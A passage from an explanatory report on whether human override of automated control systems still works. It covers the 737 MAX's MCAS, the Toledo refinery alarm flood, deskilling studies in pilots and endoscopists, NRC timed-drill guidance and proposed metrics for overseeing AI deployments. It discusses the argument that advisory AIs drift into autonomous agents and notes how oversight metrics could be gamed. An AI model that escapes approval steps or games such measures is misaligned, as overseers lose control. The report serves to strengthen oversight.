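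Investigators still disagree about the crew's part. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* summarises Ethiopia's final report, which blamed MCAS and called its activation unrecoverable. The NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures. The thrust setting and the brief trim corrections partly support the NTSB's view. But the procedures work only if pilots also control their speed and correct the trim before using the switches, and they have very little time to do this while several warnings are going off.

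MCAS is good evidence that designers can widen a function's limits until the existing means of overriding it are no longer adequate. It is weaker evidence that functions grow slowly in service, because Boeing widened the limits before any airline flew the aircraft. Reliance on a single sensor also contributed to both accidents, and would have been a bad choice even at the original limit of 0.6 degrees.

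### Does competition turn advisers into agents?

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) offered one general explanation. Some people had proposed building only tool AIs, which just give information or advice, because they seemed safer. Branwen argued that agent AIs, which act for themselves, would outcompete them for two reasons. Keeping a person in the loop is slow and expensive, and an agent can learn more because it can run the experiments it would learn most from.

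Google's cooling system fits the first reason closely, because carrying out the advice took too much effort. The cooling trials with Trane fit the second, since the software chose some actions partly to learn from them. ENEOS fits only the first, because its AI learned on a simulator before it controlled the valves.

These cases offer less evidence for the competitive part of the argument. Google's operators asked for direct control themselves, and no published account mentions a rival forcing the change. NESO has no competitor in running Britain's grid, and the pressure on it came from battery owners who wanted more business. It has also kept an approval step for three years, though Branwen might reply that a system in which one button approves 300 instructions is already halfway to being an agent. MCAS had never been a tool in Branwen's sense, and although Boeing faced intense competition,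 this mainly pushed the company to modify an old aircraft and avoid costly pilot training.

Saving human effort is therefore a better explanation than competition between firms for why approval disappears. A fairer test of the competition explanation would follow rival companies selling advisory and automatic versions of the same product, and record which version customers bought and kept.

### Drift toward the limits of safe operation

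Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described a slower process in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured work as happening inside three boundaries: bankruptcy, unacceptable workload and accidents. Managers try to avoid the first and staff the second, so everyday practice drifts toward the third. People feel costs and tiredness every day, but they may not notice the accident boundary until they cross it, especially if several layers of protection hide each small loss of safety.

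Systems also gain functions in ways that nobody chooses outright. Relaxing the cooling limits and ending Britain's planned outages both made sense at the time, but each removed some protection or practice whose value would show only when something went wrong. The assumption about pilots' reactions became outdated in a similar way. It allowed one second for noticing a problem and three more for reacting. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced the three seconds to guidance from 1968 or earlier, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Autopilots have since become more reliable, giving crews less reason to watch them, but the three-second allowance did not change.

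Drift explains other cases badly. Minnechaug started on the wrong side of the boundary, and Xcel used its lock deliberately. The idea is also too easy to apply in hindsight, because almost any accident follows a series of reasonable decisions. If drift were as strong as Rasmussen's picture suggests, organisations would seldom strengthen an override until something had gone wrong. NESO is a partial counterexample because it added a control-room post and decided to improve its backup system after engineers asked for it. Drift is better seen as a pressure that organisations can resist, though doing so takes resources.

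### The case against using the override

All of these changes may still have been worth making, because software often does the job better than people. It used less energy in the cooling trials and held the ENEOS column steadier. In Spain, it might have acted within seconds, which operators had no chance of doing. If people are worse at the task, an override will usually replace a better decision with a worse one, and making overrides easy will lead to more of them.

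People also forget to undo overrides. Meier, Aragon and colleagues (2011), in *Usability of Residential Thermostats*, collected photographs of programmable thermostats and found about half on "long-term hold", which suspends the energy-saving timetable indefinitely. Whether this wastes energy depends on the temperature held, and some people hold a frugal one. The waste is clearer in an office. If someone overrides a 60-hour weekly ventilation timetable for one evening meeting and nobody restores it, the fans run 168 hours a week, nearly three times as long.

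Overrides can also be dangerous. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, emergency cooling pumps started automatically, but operators cut back the flow because a misleading reading led them to think there was too much water. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if they had left the pumps running. The commission also blamed the operators' training and a confusing control room, so fixing those might have prevented the mistake without removing the override.

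How often people must be right depends on what each mistake costs. Let *q* be the share of overrides in which the software really was wrong, *L* the harm that such an override prevents, and *C* the cost of a needless one. Overriding does more good than harm if

*q* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If a needless override of the ventilation wastes £50 and a justified one prevents £5,000 of damage, overriding is worthwhile even if people are right only about once in a hundred times. With emergency cooling, a needless override can be as disastrous as failing to make a necessary one, so people have to be right more than half the time. This is a reason to restrict who may override a protective system and on what evidence, but to let anyone in the building use the fans' switch.

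Making overrides expire keeps forgotten ones from staying in force, which works well for the fans but can be dangerous in a system like MCAS. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with their electric trim, but about five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS could start again, still acting on the same faulty sensor.

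## Warning signs that manual override no longer works

A mechanic trying the 737 MAX's trim wheel on the ground would have found it easy to turn, so checking that a manual control moves is not enough. An inspector also has to look at who would use it and under what conditions. The signs below follow the six conditions of a usable override, and each has a rank:

- **Proof:** a test or a measurement has shown the override falling short.
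- **Strong:** the override will probably fail unless the innocent explanation is true.
- **Prompt:** working overrides often show the same sign, so it is only a reason to run a test.

| Condition | What an inspector could observe | Possible innocent explanation | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Operators have to call someone before taking over. | A wrong override would be dangerous, and someone always answers. | Strong |
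| Permission | Staff must justify departing from the software, but not following it. | Engineers use the explanations to improve the software. | Prompt |
| Control path | The manual control stops working when the software's server is off. | A second control works, and the test missed it. | Proof |
| Control path | The only off switch also stops unrelated systems. | People can manage without those systems for long enough. | Strong |
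| Awareness | Alarms arrive faster than anyone can read them. | The plant is starting up, or one faulty sensor keeps repeating. | Strong |
| Awareness | Operators cannot explain what the software is doing. | They can still tell whether the process is safe. | Prompt |
| Time | The measured response takes longer than the process allows. | Automatic protection acts first, and nobody relies on the operator. | Proof |
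| Time | The backup handles fewer actions an hour than the software sends. | People can run the process more crudely, with fewer actions. | Strong |
| Skill | Nobody on shift has run the process by hand. | The job is simple, or staff practise on a good simulator. | Strong |
| Skill | There is no record of a recent successful use or drill. | Staff take over often but don't log it. | Prompt |
| Bearable cost | The roster has too few people for manual running. | The plan is to shut down safely instead. | Strong |
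| Bearable cost | Managers keep postponing drills. | The plant has had an unusually busy year. | Prompt |

The ranks are judgements drawn from the cases and experiments. Nobody seems to have measured how well such signs predict a failed takeover.

### Permission: asking first and explaining afterwards

The written procedure shows who may take over, but not who does in practice. To find out, an inspector could ask several operators, including some on the night shift, when they last took over, whether they called anyone first and what happened afterwards. The operators at Yokkaichi were allowed to stop the AI, yet several times during the 35-day test they phoned a colleague to ask about stopping it.

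Having to explain each rejection can discourage operators from rejecting recommendations, even if they need nobody's approval. Suppose accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it means writing a three-minute note. An operator who rejects 20 recommendations in a shift then spends an hour writing. Britain's control room engineers face a milder version of this pressure, since a live display shows them when they have skipped a cheaper unit.

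Engineers learn that the software is wrong from the notes operators write when they reject its recommendations, but requiring these notes can also discourage operators from rejecting them. An inspector can find out which purpose the notes serve by asking whether anyone has ever changed the software because of one, and whether managers also question operators who accept bad recommendations. Counting rejections isn't enough, because operators reject few recommendations when the software is good and also when they are intimidated.

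### Control path: shared servers and shared switches

The simplest check is to disconnect the software at a safe time and try the manual control. If that isn't allowed, an inspector can use the network drawings to trace the route from the button to the equipment. A button that sends its command through the optimiser's server is a strong warning sign. A spare server helps if the first one breaks down, but not if both run the same faulty program or are infected with the same malware.

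The inspector should also ask what else each off switch stops. At Minnechaug, cutting the breakers would have taken other essential systems offline. On the 737 MAX, the cutout switches stopped MCAS but also disconnected the electric trim that the pilots needed to undo its effects. Staff may be willing to use such a switch for a minute but not for a day, so the inspector should ask how long they could manage without everything it turns off.

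### Awareness: the Toledo alarm flood

On 20 September 2022, a fire at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two brothers who worked there, Ben and Max Morrissey. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) shows how people can have working manual controls and still lose track of the process.

The trouble began that morning, when the unit that normally received naphtha, a flammable liquid, went into emergency shutdown. Late in the afternoon a large change in the crude oil feed upset the main distillation tower. The evening then went as follows:

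| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:41 | An operator opens a valve to send excess naphtha to a gas plant. The naphtha later overflows into a drum meant for fuel gas. |
| 18:10 | The drum's high-level alarm sounds. |
| 18:17 | A control room operator radios colleagues outside to check the drum. They start draining it. |
| 18:46 | Naphtha released from the drum onto the ground has formed a vapour cloud, which ignites. |
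| 19:04 | Someone closes the valve to the gas plant. |

In the seven minutes before the radio call, the console received 55 alarms. The drum's alarm was colour-coded as high priority, but so many others were arriving that the colour may not have helped. One operator recalled that "almost everything's in manual and alarms are still just pouring in".

A common industry threshold for an alarm flood is more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes. The console, which normally had one operator, received 3,712 alarms in 12 hours. In the last two hours, it received between 24 and 281 every 10 minutes. If each alarm took a minute to handle, the worst 10 minutes would have required about 28 operators.

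The most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes, for high flow from the gas plant into the drum, could have led the operators to the cause. At 18:30 it sounded 22 times in one minute, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. An operator had also temporarily hidden two high-level alarms on the overflowing tower, which is a normal way to reduce repeats but here removed another clue.

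Average alarm figures would not have warned an inspector. The industry standard recommends keeping a console in alarm flood for less than about 1 percent of the time, measured over at least 30 days. That allows about 7.2 hours a month, which could all fall on one operator's shift. The Toledo console met BP's own targets in January and February. It averaged 9.5 alarms an hour on the day before the fire and 254.5 an hour on the day of the fire.

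An inspector should therefore ask for the alarm records from the worst 10 minutes and the worst shift, and check what was happening in the plant at those times. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reports that the refinery's new owner has begun measuring alarm floods daily and monthly and reviewing every console that exceeds a set number of alarms in 10 minutes.

An alarm flood can also have a simple fix. Six alarms accounted for 47 percent of the 765 activations in the last 75 minutes, so better settings could have removed many of the repeats. The refinery relied on operators to prevent an overflow, so it did not lose its override because software had gained functions. The board recommended engineered safeguards that would not depend on people alone.

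Too many alerts may also wear people down over a day. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analysed 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal. With AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 49.9 percent of patients during their first three procedures of the day and 39.9 percent after that. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40 percent. Alert fatigue would explain the drop, but the study did not measure fatigue.

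Operators may also misread a display if nobody tells them that its meaning has changed. Maintenance at Toledo in 2022 accidentally changed the meaning of a water-level display, so that water would overflow inside a vessel at a reading of 69 percent instead of 100. An inspector could ask operators what reading would worry them, then compare their answers with the engineers' figures.

### Time: whether the backup can carry the work

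An inspector can estimate how many people manual running would need from

*n* = *at* / 60

where *a* is the number of actions an hour and *t* is the minutes each one takes. A process that needs 120 actions an hour at two minutes each would keep four people busy without a break. If the shift has two, manual running will fall behind unless they can manage with fewer actions, as Britain's engineers could by instructing a few large power stations.

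This figure needs recalculating whenever the software takes on more work. A telephone backup that could handle every unit in 2023 may be far too slow in 2026, even though the backup itself has not changed.

Response times also need checking. Imperial's plan in the American Southwest relied on gas turbines that were too slow. Plans often assume that the operator notices the first alarm at once. At Toledo it took seven minutes just to send someone to look at the drum, so an inspector should ask how long it can take to notice an alarm on a bad day.

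Some processes move too fast for people to respond, such as the last seconds of Spain's voltage rise. The lack of a manual response is not a fault there if automatic protection is reliable, but it is a fault if the safety case still depends on the operator.

### Skill: what the experiments found

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea that more automation helps people while it works but leaves them worse off when it fails. This is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

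In the meta-analysis, people tended to perform better with more automation while it worked, but worse after they had to take over. For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the versions of a system by how much they automated and compared this with how well people did, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (the same order). The correlation averaged +0.51 across 16 experiments for performance while the automation worked, and −0.34 across nine for performance after people had to take over.

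The harm looked greatest where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. There the correlation for taking over was −0.90, although this figure appears to come from only two experiments. An inspector could still usefully check whether the software now makes choices that operators used to make.

Most of the participants were students, and such experiments mainly test how people cope after a session with automation rather than years of it. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for the trade-off with expert operators in a full nuclear simulator and did not find it.

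Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test, because the simulated failure was in a plant valve while the software helping the operators kept working. They add that there may have been too few crews to detect a difference, and that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. These objections are fair, but Wickens and colleagues also accept that their 18 experiments lacked real operators in complex settings and that the question remains open. A high degree of automation is therefore only a reason to test whether manual override still works.

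#### Airline pilots: steady hands, weaker diagnosis

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different parts of the automation removed. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (which shows the pilot how to steer) turned off, yet the group's hand-flying skills were mostly intact.

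Navigating without the flight computer went much worse. None of the pilots practised it. They could tune the radio equipment and reach the first beacon, but many then lost track of what came next:

| Step | Pilots who got it wrong |
|---|---|
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
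| Flying the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without any of the errors that the researchers counted.

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the others, and 12 followed it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, which was a harder problem, 15 pilots slowed until the stall warning went off.

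An operator who spots a fault in a demonstration may still be unable to diagnose it. Training records also offer little reassurance, because pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest. Casner and his colleagues suggest that the pilots' training may have covered only a few familiar failures.

Operators can also make more mistakes when they take over only part of the job. After abandoning a landing, pilots strayed from their assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases when they steered by hand but left the engine thrust automatic, and in 2 of 32 when they controlled the thrust as well. If operators can switch off one function at a time, an inspector should ask whether they have practised the different combinations of manual and automatic control.

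Casner and colleagues link the weaker skills to attention. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. The study is good evidence that some of these pilots' skills were weak in 2014. It is weaker evidence that automation was the cause, because it had no earlier scores for the pilots and no comparison group that had flown with less automation.

#### Endoscopists: two studies that disagree

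*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. It compares 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent afterwards when working without it.

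The 6-percentage-point drop had a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If AI caused the drop, skill or effort can fade within months, even in people who still work unaided on many days.

Several other things could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The largest drops came at the two centres with the highest starting rates, and those rates might have fallen towards the average anyway. The study also had no data on how long doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss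 of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

With AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, compared with 28.4 percent before AI was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant. Lost skill alone would not easily explain a lower rate, unless the AI failed to make up for it. A change in patients or workload could lower detection rates both with and without AI.

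Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
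| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but this is weak evidence of learning because the difference almost disappeared when the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination. Three doctors with below-average rates did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's figure.

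The Norwegian study was prospective and much larger, so it deserves more weight on whether a limited period with AI does lasting harm. It doesn't rule out a small loss, or one that takes years. The two studies also use different measures, and the Norwegian doctors were tested after the AI was removed, while the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without it. That switching may encourage doctors to relax briefly.

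If nobody on shift has run the process by hand, the operators may never have had the skill to do so. Their use of AI is a weaker sign, and an inspector should not assume from it that they have lost their skill. Norsk Hydro had machines that no current employee had ever run manually. At Toledo, control room operators often qualified for the crude unit with little or no experience of upsets, and the unit had no simulator, although at least one other unit did.

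### Bearable cost: rosters, drills and shutdowns

An inspector can compare the roster with the number of people needed to run the site manually, including cover for nights and leave. If the site plans to shut down instead, the inspector then needs to establish whether anyone would really do it. Staff may hesitate because a needless shutdown causes a loss that everyone can see, while carrying on may cause no harm.

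At Toledo, the crude tower was in trouble for hours, and the refinery had no guidance on which conditions should lead operators to shut it down or just circulate the liquid inside it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought either step would probably have let them cope with the alarms. It recommended a policy that clearly gives employees the authority to stop unsafe work. The board put the damage, including lost use of the refinery, at about $597 million. A site is in a much better position if it has written shutdown triggers and examples of managers backing an operator whose shutdown proved unnecessary.

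Postponed drills are harder to interpret. A plant may delay a drill because of a heatwave and hold it a month later. But if managers postpone it every time because running the plant manually would cost too much, they have more or less admitted that they could not bear the cost of a real takeover either.

### Why no single sign is enough

Most of these signs also appear where the override works. Suppose 20 of 100 overrides no longer work, and a certain sign appears in 80 percent of those and 30 percent of the working ones. An inspector would see the sign in 16 overrides that don't work and 24 that do, so an override with the sign would still be more likely to work than not.

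If a second sign were equally informative and independent of the first, it would raise the chance that the override exists in name only from 40 to 64 percent. But signs often share a cause. A plant that is short of staff will postpone drills, have fewer practised operators and struggle to fill a manual roster, so these three signs together may be only slightly stronger evidence than one alone.

Good inspection results can mislead too, because an override needs all six conditions at once. If each had a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, all six would hold 53 percent of the time. An inspector who checks only the switch, the permission and the training records still doesn't know whether there is enough time to use the override.

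An override that worked once may not work the next time. In November 2019, naphtha overflowed into the same drum at Toledo, and operators closed the valve before any reached the furnaces. The refinery added no engineered safeguard against another overflow and did not effectively tell its control room operators what had happened. During the 2022 overflow, the valve stayed open for 83 minutes.

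## Testing override with timed drills

Warning signs can suggest that an override no longer works, but confirming it requires timing people as they take over. American nuclear regulators have worked out in detail what such a test needs, because some reactors rely on operators to reach a valve or a circuit breaker before a fire does serious harm.

### How nuclear plants came to rely on manual actions

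In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged the cables of safety systems meant to back each other up. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then required plants to keep such systems apart, for instance with a barrier that could withstand fire for three hours. In the early 1990s a common barrier material, Thermo-Lag, turned out to fail sooner than it should. Instead of upgrading it, some plants planned to send operators to work the equipment by hand, without asking the NRC for approval.

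These plants had an override on paper, and the regulator needed a way to judge whether it would work. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007) gives the agency's staff criteria for doing so. It calls an action feasible if people can complete it in the time available, and reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly under varying conditions. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible, but not that it is reliable.

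| Criterion | What the NRC looks for | How an action could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Enough time to act, plus extra for delays that a drill can't reproduce. | The plan assumes a slow fire, and a fast one breaks out. |
| Access | Operators can reach the equipment and get out again. | The only route is full of smoke. |
| Working equipment | The equipment, its power supply and any tools still work. | Fire damage makes a motor jam a valve too tightly to turn by hand. |
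| Indications | Operators can see that they need to act, and whether it worked. | One fault makes several displays wrong, but together they look normal. |
| Communications | People can coordinate despite noise and breathing masks. | Nobody can hear the radio. |
| Procedures | Written steps tell operators when to act and what to do. | Operators have to study the instructions at length first. |
| Staffing | Every shift has enough qualified people with no other job during a fire. | The operator is also fighting the fire. |
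| Training | Everyone who may have to act has practised, in protective gear if necessary. | An operator has never worked in a breathing mask. |
| Demonstration | A randomly chosen crew does the job against the clock. | Managers pick the crew that trained last week. |

The criteria cover control path, awareness, time and skill. They do not cover permission or bearable cost separately, presumably because the procedures already tell operators to act and damage to a reactor would cost far more than overriding the software. A company that adapts the criteria to other software would need to add both.

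Applying the criteria takes some work. One plant's evaluation, *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, includes photographs of the equipment operators would handle, sketches of the fire areas and estimates of how fast smoke detectors respond.

The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), which covers digital controls, discusses the control path in more detail. One hidden design flaw can disable several copies of the same system at once. A plant may count on operators as the backup only if the displays and controls they use are unlikely to fail from the same flaw. The manual control should therefore connect downstream of the equipment that might fail. At the water tank, the switch would be wired to the pump's motor circuit, downstream of both the optimiser and the controller.

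These documents guide reviewers but are not binding rules, and they may change. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NRC wants to remove outdated requirements for existing and new reactors, but the article does not mention manual actions.

### Calculating the time margin

With the response split into four steps, the time margin is:

margin = *T*available − (*T*detection + *T*diagnosis + *T*decision + *T*execution)

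Suppose a stuck valve will make the tank overflow in 10 minutes. The operator needs 3 minutes to notice, 2 to find the cause, 2 to decide what to do and 2 to do it:

10 − (3 + 2 + 2 + 2) = 1 minute

The utility then connects the tank's software to a neighbouring town's water system. When the level rises, the operator now has to work out which system is sending the extra water, and diagnosis takes 3 minutes longer:

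10 − (3 + 5 + 2 + 2) = −2 minutes

The tank now overflows two minutes before the operator finishes. The override button is the same one as before, and it still works.

Software can also reduce the time operators have to take over. If the water rises by 10 centimetres a minute, a tank that starts at 3 metres reaches its 4-metre limit in 10 minutes. If the optimiser has already filled the tank to 3.8 metres to use cheap electricity, it reaches the limit in 2 minutes.

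In the NRC's fire guide, executing an action includes fetching tools, travelling to the equipment and checking that the action worked. Plants following the guide also assume that equipment fails at the worst moment, which may be while the crew is still locating the fire.

If a drill takes too long, a plant can store the tools nearer the equipment or split the work among more people, then repeat the drill. It can also recalculate the time available if the first estimate was too cautious. If none of this is enough, the plant needs protection that doesn't depend on the operator, such as fire barriers or automatic suppression. Some events move too fast for more practice to help, as in the last seconds before San Diego lost power.

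### How much margin is enough

A drill is usually easier than the real event, so a margin of one minute is thin. In 2004 the NRC asked six experts, five of them its own staff, how much extra time to allow. In one example, two operators had to protect a cooling system by pulling circuit breakers and closing a valve. The experts assumed this would take 24 minutes in a drill, then added time for problems such as smoke, water on the floor and stress. Their totals ranged from 28 to 46 minutes.

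In a harder example, the fire had already closed three valves that the operators were trying to keep open. The drill took 32 minutes, and the experts' additions raised that to between 43 and 60. They concluded that the available time should be at least twice the drill time. By that standard, the tank's nine-minute response would require 18 available minutes, so the override was inadequate even before the new connection.

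The NRC published the factor of two as an illustration, not a requirement. The factor rests on judgement because a search found little relevant data. The evidence for running a drill is stronger. In one extreme case, plant staff had estimated that a complex set of actions would take 30 minutes, but a fairly realistic demonstration took nearly 90.

The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), which covers manual actions more generally, accepts a different margin, equal to the longest time needed to recover from any one plausible mistake. If the margin is small, such as less than 30 minutes, NRC reviewers look more closely and the plant should check its estimate by at least two methods.

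### Why the slowest crew matters

Suppose crews have 10 minutes to stop the tank from overflowing, and five crews take 7, 8, 8, 9 and 13 minutes in practice. The average is 9 minutes, but the slowest crew finishes three minutes too late. If the crews share the shifts equally, that crew will be on duty for about one emergency in five.

The NRC's 2016 guidance therefore sets two tests. The crews' average time must not exceed the plant's estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must be less than the time available. At existing plants, every crew takes part. If the utility had estimated nine minutes, the five crews above would pass the first test but fail the second.

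The older fire guide requires only one randomly chosen crew to demonstrate an action, and relies on extra time to account for the others. Putting every crew through a full demonstration within a year may be impractical, according to the guide. Testing one crew needs fewer demonstrations but gives weaker evidence. In the tank example, a random choice would miss the slow crew four times out of five.

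The slowest *credible* crew is the slowest that a site could normally expect to have on duty. That might be the smallest crew allowed at night, made up of the least experienced staff, with one person at the far end of the site. It doesn't have to account for rare events, such as two people falling ill at once. Managers should decide what counts as credible before the drill, because they may be tempted to dismiss an embarrassing time as an exception.

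### What a run of successful drills can prove

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule for complications they have not yet seen. After *n* operations without the complication, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*. The same rule applies to drills, so after 30 drills without a failure, the override's failure rate could still be as high as about 10 percent.

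The rule estimates the highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible after a perfect record. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the failure rate were 10 percent, 30 successes in a row would happen about 4 percent of the time. A single failure in 30 drills would raise the upper limit to about 15 percent.

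This is an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits makes the result even more pessimistic. A site therefore learns more from 30 drills of the whole takeover than from 30 separate tests of each of the six conditions.

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, points out that the calculation requires independent trials with a constant chance of failure. Thirty drills by one crew on the same fault don't qualify, because the crew learns the answer. They are also weak evidence about other crews or faults. If the software changes after 20 drills, those drills may no longer count.

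The NRC's experts had in mind something like 95 percent confidence that an action would fail no more than 1 percent of the time, though they thought exact numerical goals impractical. By the rule above, reaching that confidence would take 300 drills without a failure, or 25 years of monthly drills.

Recording times makes each drill more useful. A crew that finishes in 5 minutes and one that finishes in 9 minutes 50 seconds both pass a 10-minute test, but the second has almost no time to spare for a stiff valve or a wrong turn.

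### Announced, simulated and live drills

An announced drill is good for training and for checking that people know the steps, but it tests detection poorly because everyone is already watching for trouble. At the tank, a warned operator might notice the rising level at once and finish in 6 minutes instead of 9, making the margin look like 4 minutes instead of 1.

An unannounced drill tests whether the crew notices a problem, but the crew may take risks because it believes the emergency is real, or ignore a real alarm because it assumes the alarm is a drill. A reasonable compromise is to tell the crew the month of the drill but not the day, and to have an observer who can stop it. Seeded faults, which are known errors introduced safely, can test detection without a full takeover.

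The drill should leave ordinary obstacles in place, even if the crew knows the date. The NRC's fire guide says that staff should not collect tools or loosen usually stiff valve wheels beforehand. People should start where they usually work, and wear breathing masks if they would need them in a fire.

Simulators let crews practise failures that would be too dangerous to create in a real plant. The 2016 guidance requires a simulator that closely matches the plant and runs in real time. For work outside the control room, crews must use the actual equipment or an accurate copy. A simulator can still mislead crews if it is easier to operate than the real equipment, as the trim wheel in 737 MAX simulators was, or if nobody has updated it since the control software gained its latest functions.

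Live reversion means switching off the software while the real process is running. It is the best test of the control path and shows how the process behaves without the software. It can also cause the accident that the override is supposed to prevent. Suppose each live drill has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious upset. One drill may be worth that risk, but 300 drills would have a 26 percent chance of causing at least one serious upset.

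The fire guide says that demonstrations must not endanger staff or the plant's safe operation. An operator may have to talk through turning a valve while the reactor is running, and the plant can time the real movement during a shutdown. Other sites could similarly practise the whole takeover on a simulator and test the physical switch during maintenance. For a live drill, they can choose a quiet period, switch off one section at a time and agree in advance when to turn the software back on. At the tank, that could mean starting the drill at 3 metres and stopping it at 3.5.

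### Changes that should trigger another drill

The result of a successful drill applies to the system and crew tested. The NRC's 2016 guidance calls for a review when a change could significantly affect safety and alters what operators do, the order or timing of their actions, or their overall workload. Plants must keep monitoring whether operators can still do the job, but they don't have to repeat the full validation at regular intervals. For complex actions, the fire guide also calls for periodic demonstrations.

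Connections between systems deserve particular attention. The NRC notes that digital upgrades can join functions that used to run on separate equipment, and the joined systems may share networks, controllers, power supplies or displays. The table below applies these ideas to control software more broadly.

| Change | What it could affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The software controls more equipment or connects to another system. | Diagnosis, execution and what the off switch stops | The full timed drill |
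| The process runs closer to its limits. | Time available | The margin calculation, then a drill if the margin has shrunk |
| Engineers change alarms or displays. | Detection and diagnosis | An unannounced simulator drill |
| The crew gets smaller, or each operator gets more equipment. | Every part of the response | A drill with the smallest permitted crew |
| The company moves a server or retires a backup. | Control path | A live test of the switch and the fallback |
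| A drill or a real takeover fails. | Whatever caused the failure | The full drill, after the repair |

Software may change every week, and no site can run a full drill each time. Engineers can recalculate the margin after each change and hold a drill when it falls below a set level. They should compare the new margin with the margin at the last drill, not the margin before the latest update. If the tank starts with a one-minute margin and each update adds 20 seconds to diagnosis, no single update seems worth a drill, but the fourth makes the margin negative.

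## Measuring override in AI deployments

A drill shows whether a particular crew could take over from a particular version of the software. Both keep changing between drills, so an organisation also needs data from ordinary work. The six measures below would suit both AI that advises people and AI that acts directly.

| Measure | Formula | Data needed | How someone could game it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
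| Unapproved action types | Types of action carried out without approval ÷ all types carried out, for each release | Action logs and permission settings | Put risky and harmless actions in one type | Proposal |
| Catch rate | Wrong actions that people catch ÷ all wrong actions | An independent audit or seeded faults | Seed obvious faults, or define "wrong" narrowly | Established in medical testing as sensitivity |
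| False override rate | Correct actions that people override ÷ all correct actions | The same audit | Discourage all overrides | Established as the false-positive rate |
| Discovery time | Time of discovery − time of the wrong action | Time-stamped logs and incident records | Leave out errors that nobody has found yet | Established in cybersecurity |
| Manual capacity | Work done to standard with the AI off ÷ work done with it on | A drill with an ordinary shift | Pick a quiet day and bring in extra staff | Proposal |
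| Shared dependencies | Number of things that both the AI and the override need | Network and power drawings, supplier lists, a live test | Stop the list at the company's own equipment | The analysis is established in nuclear engineering; the count is a proposal |

"Established" here means that people in some field already use the formula. Using any of these formulas to judge manual override is still a proposal.

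The first measure depends on how finely an organisation divides its actions into types. A single type for "submit a web form" would cover both a search and a report to the police. Types should differ by how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. Batch approvals, like those in Britain's control room, need their own type.

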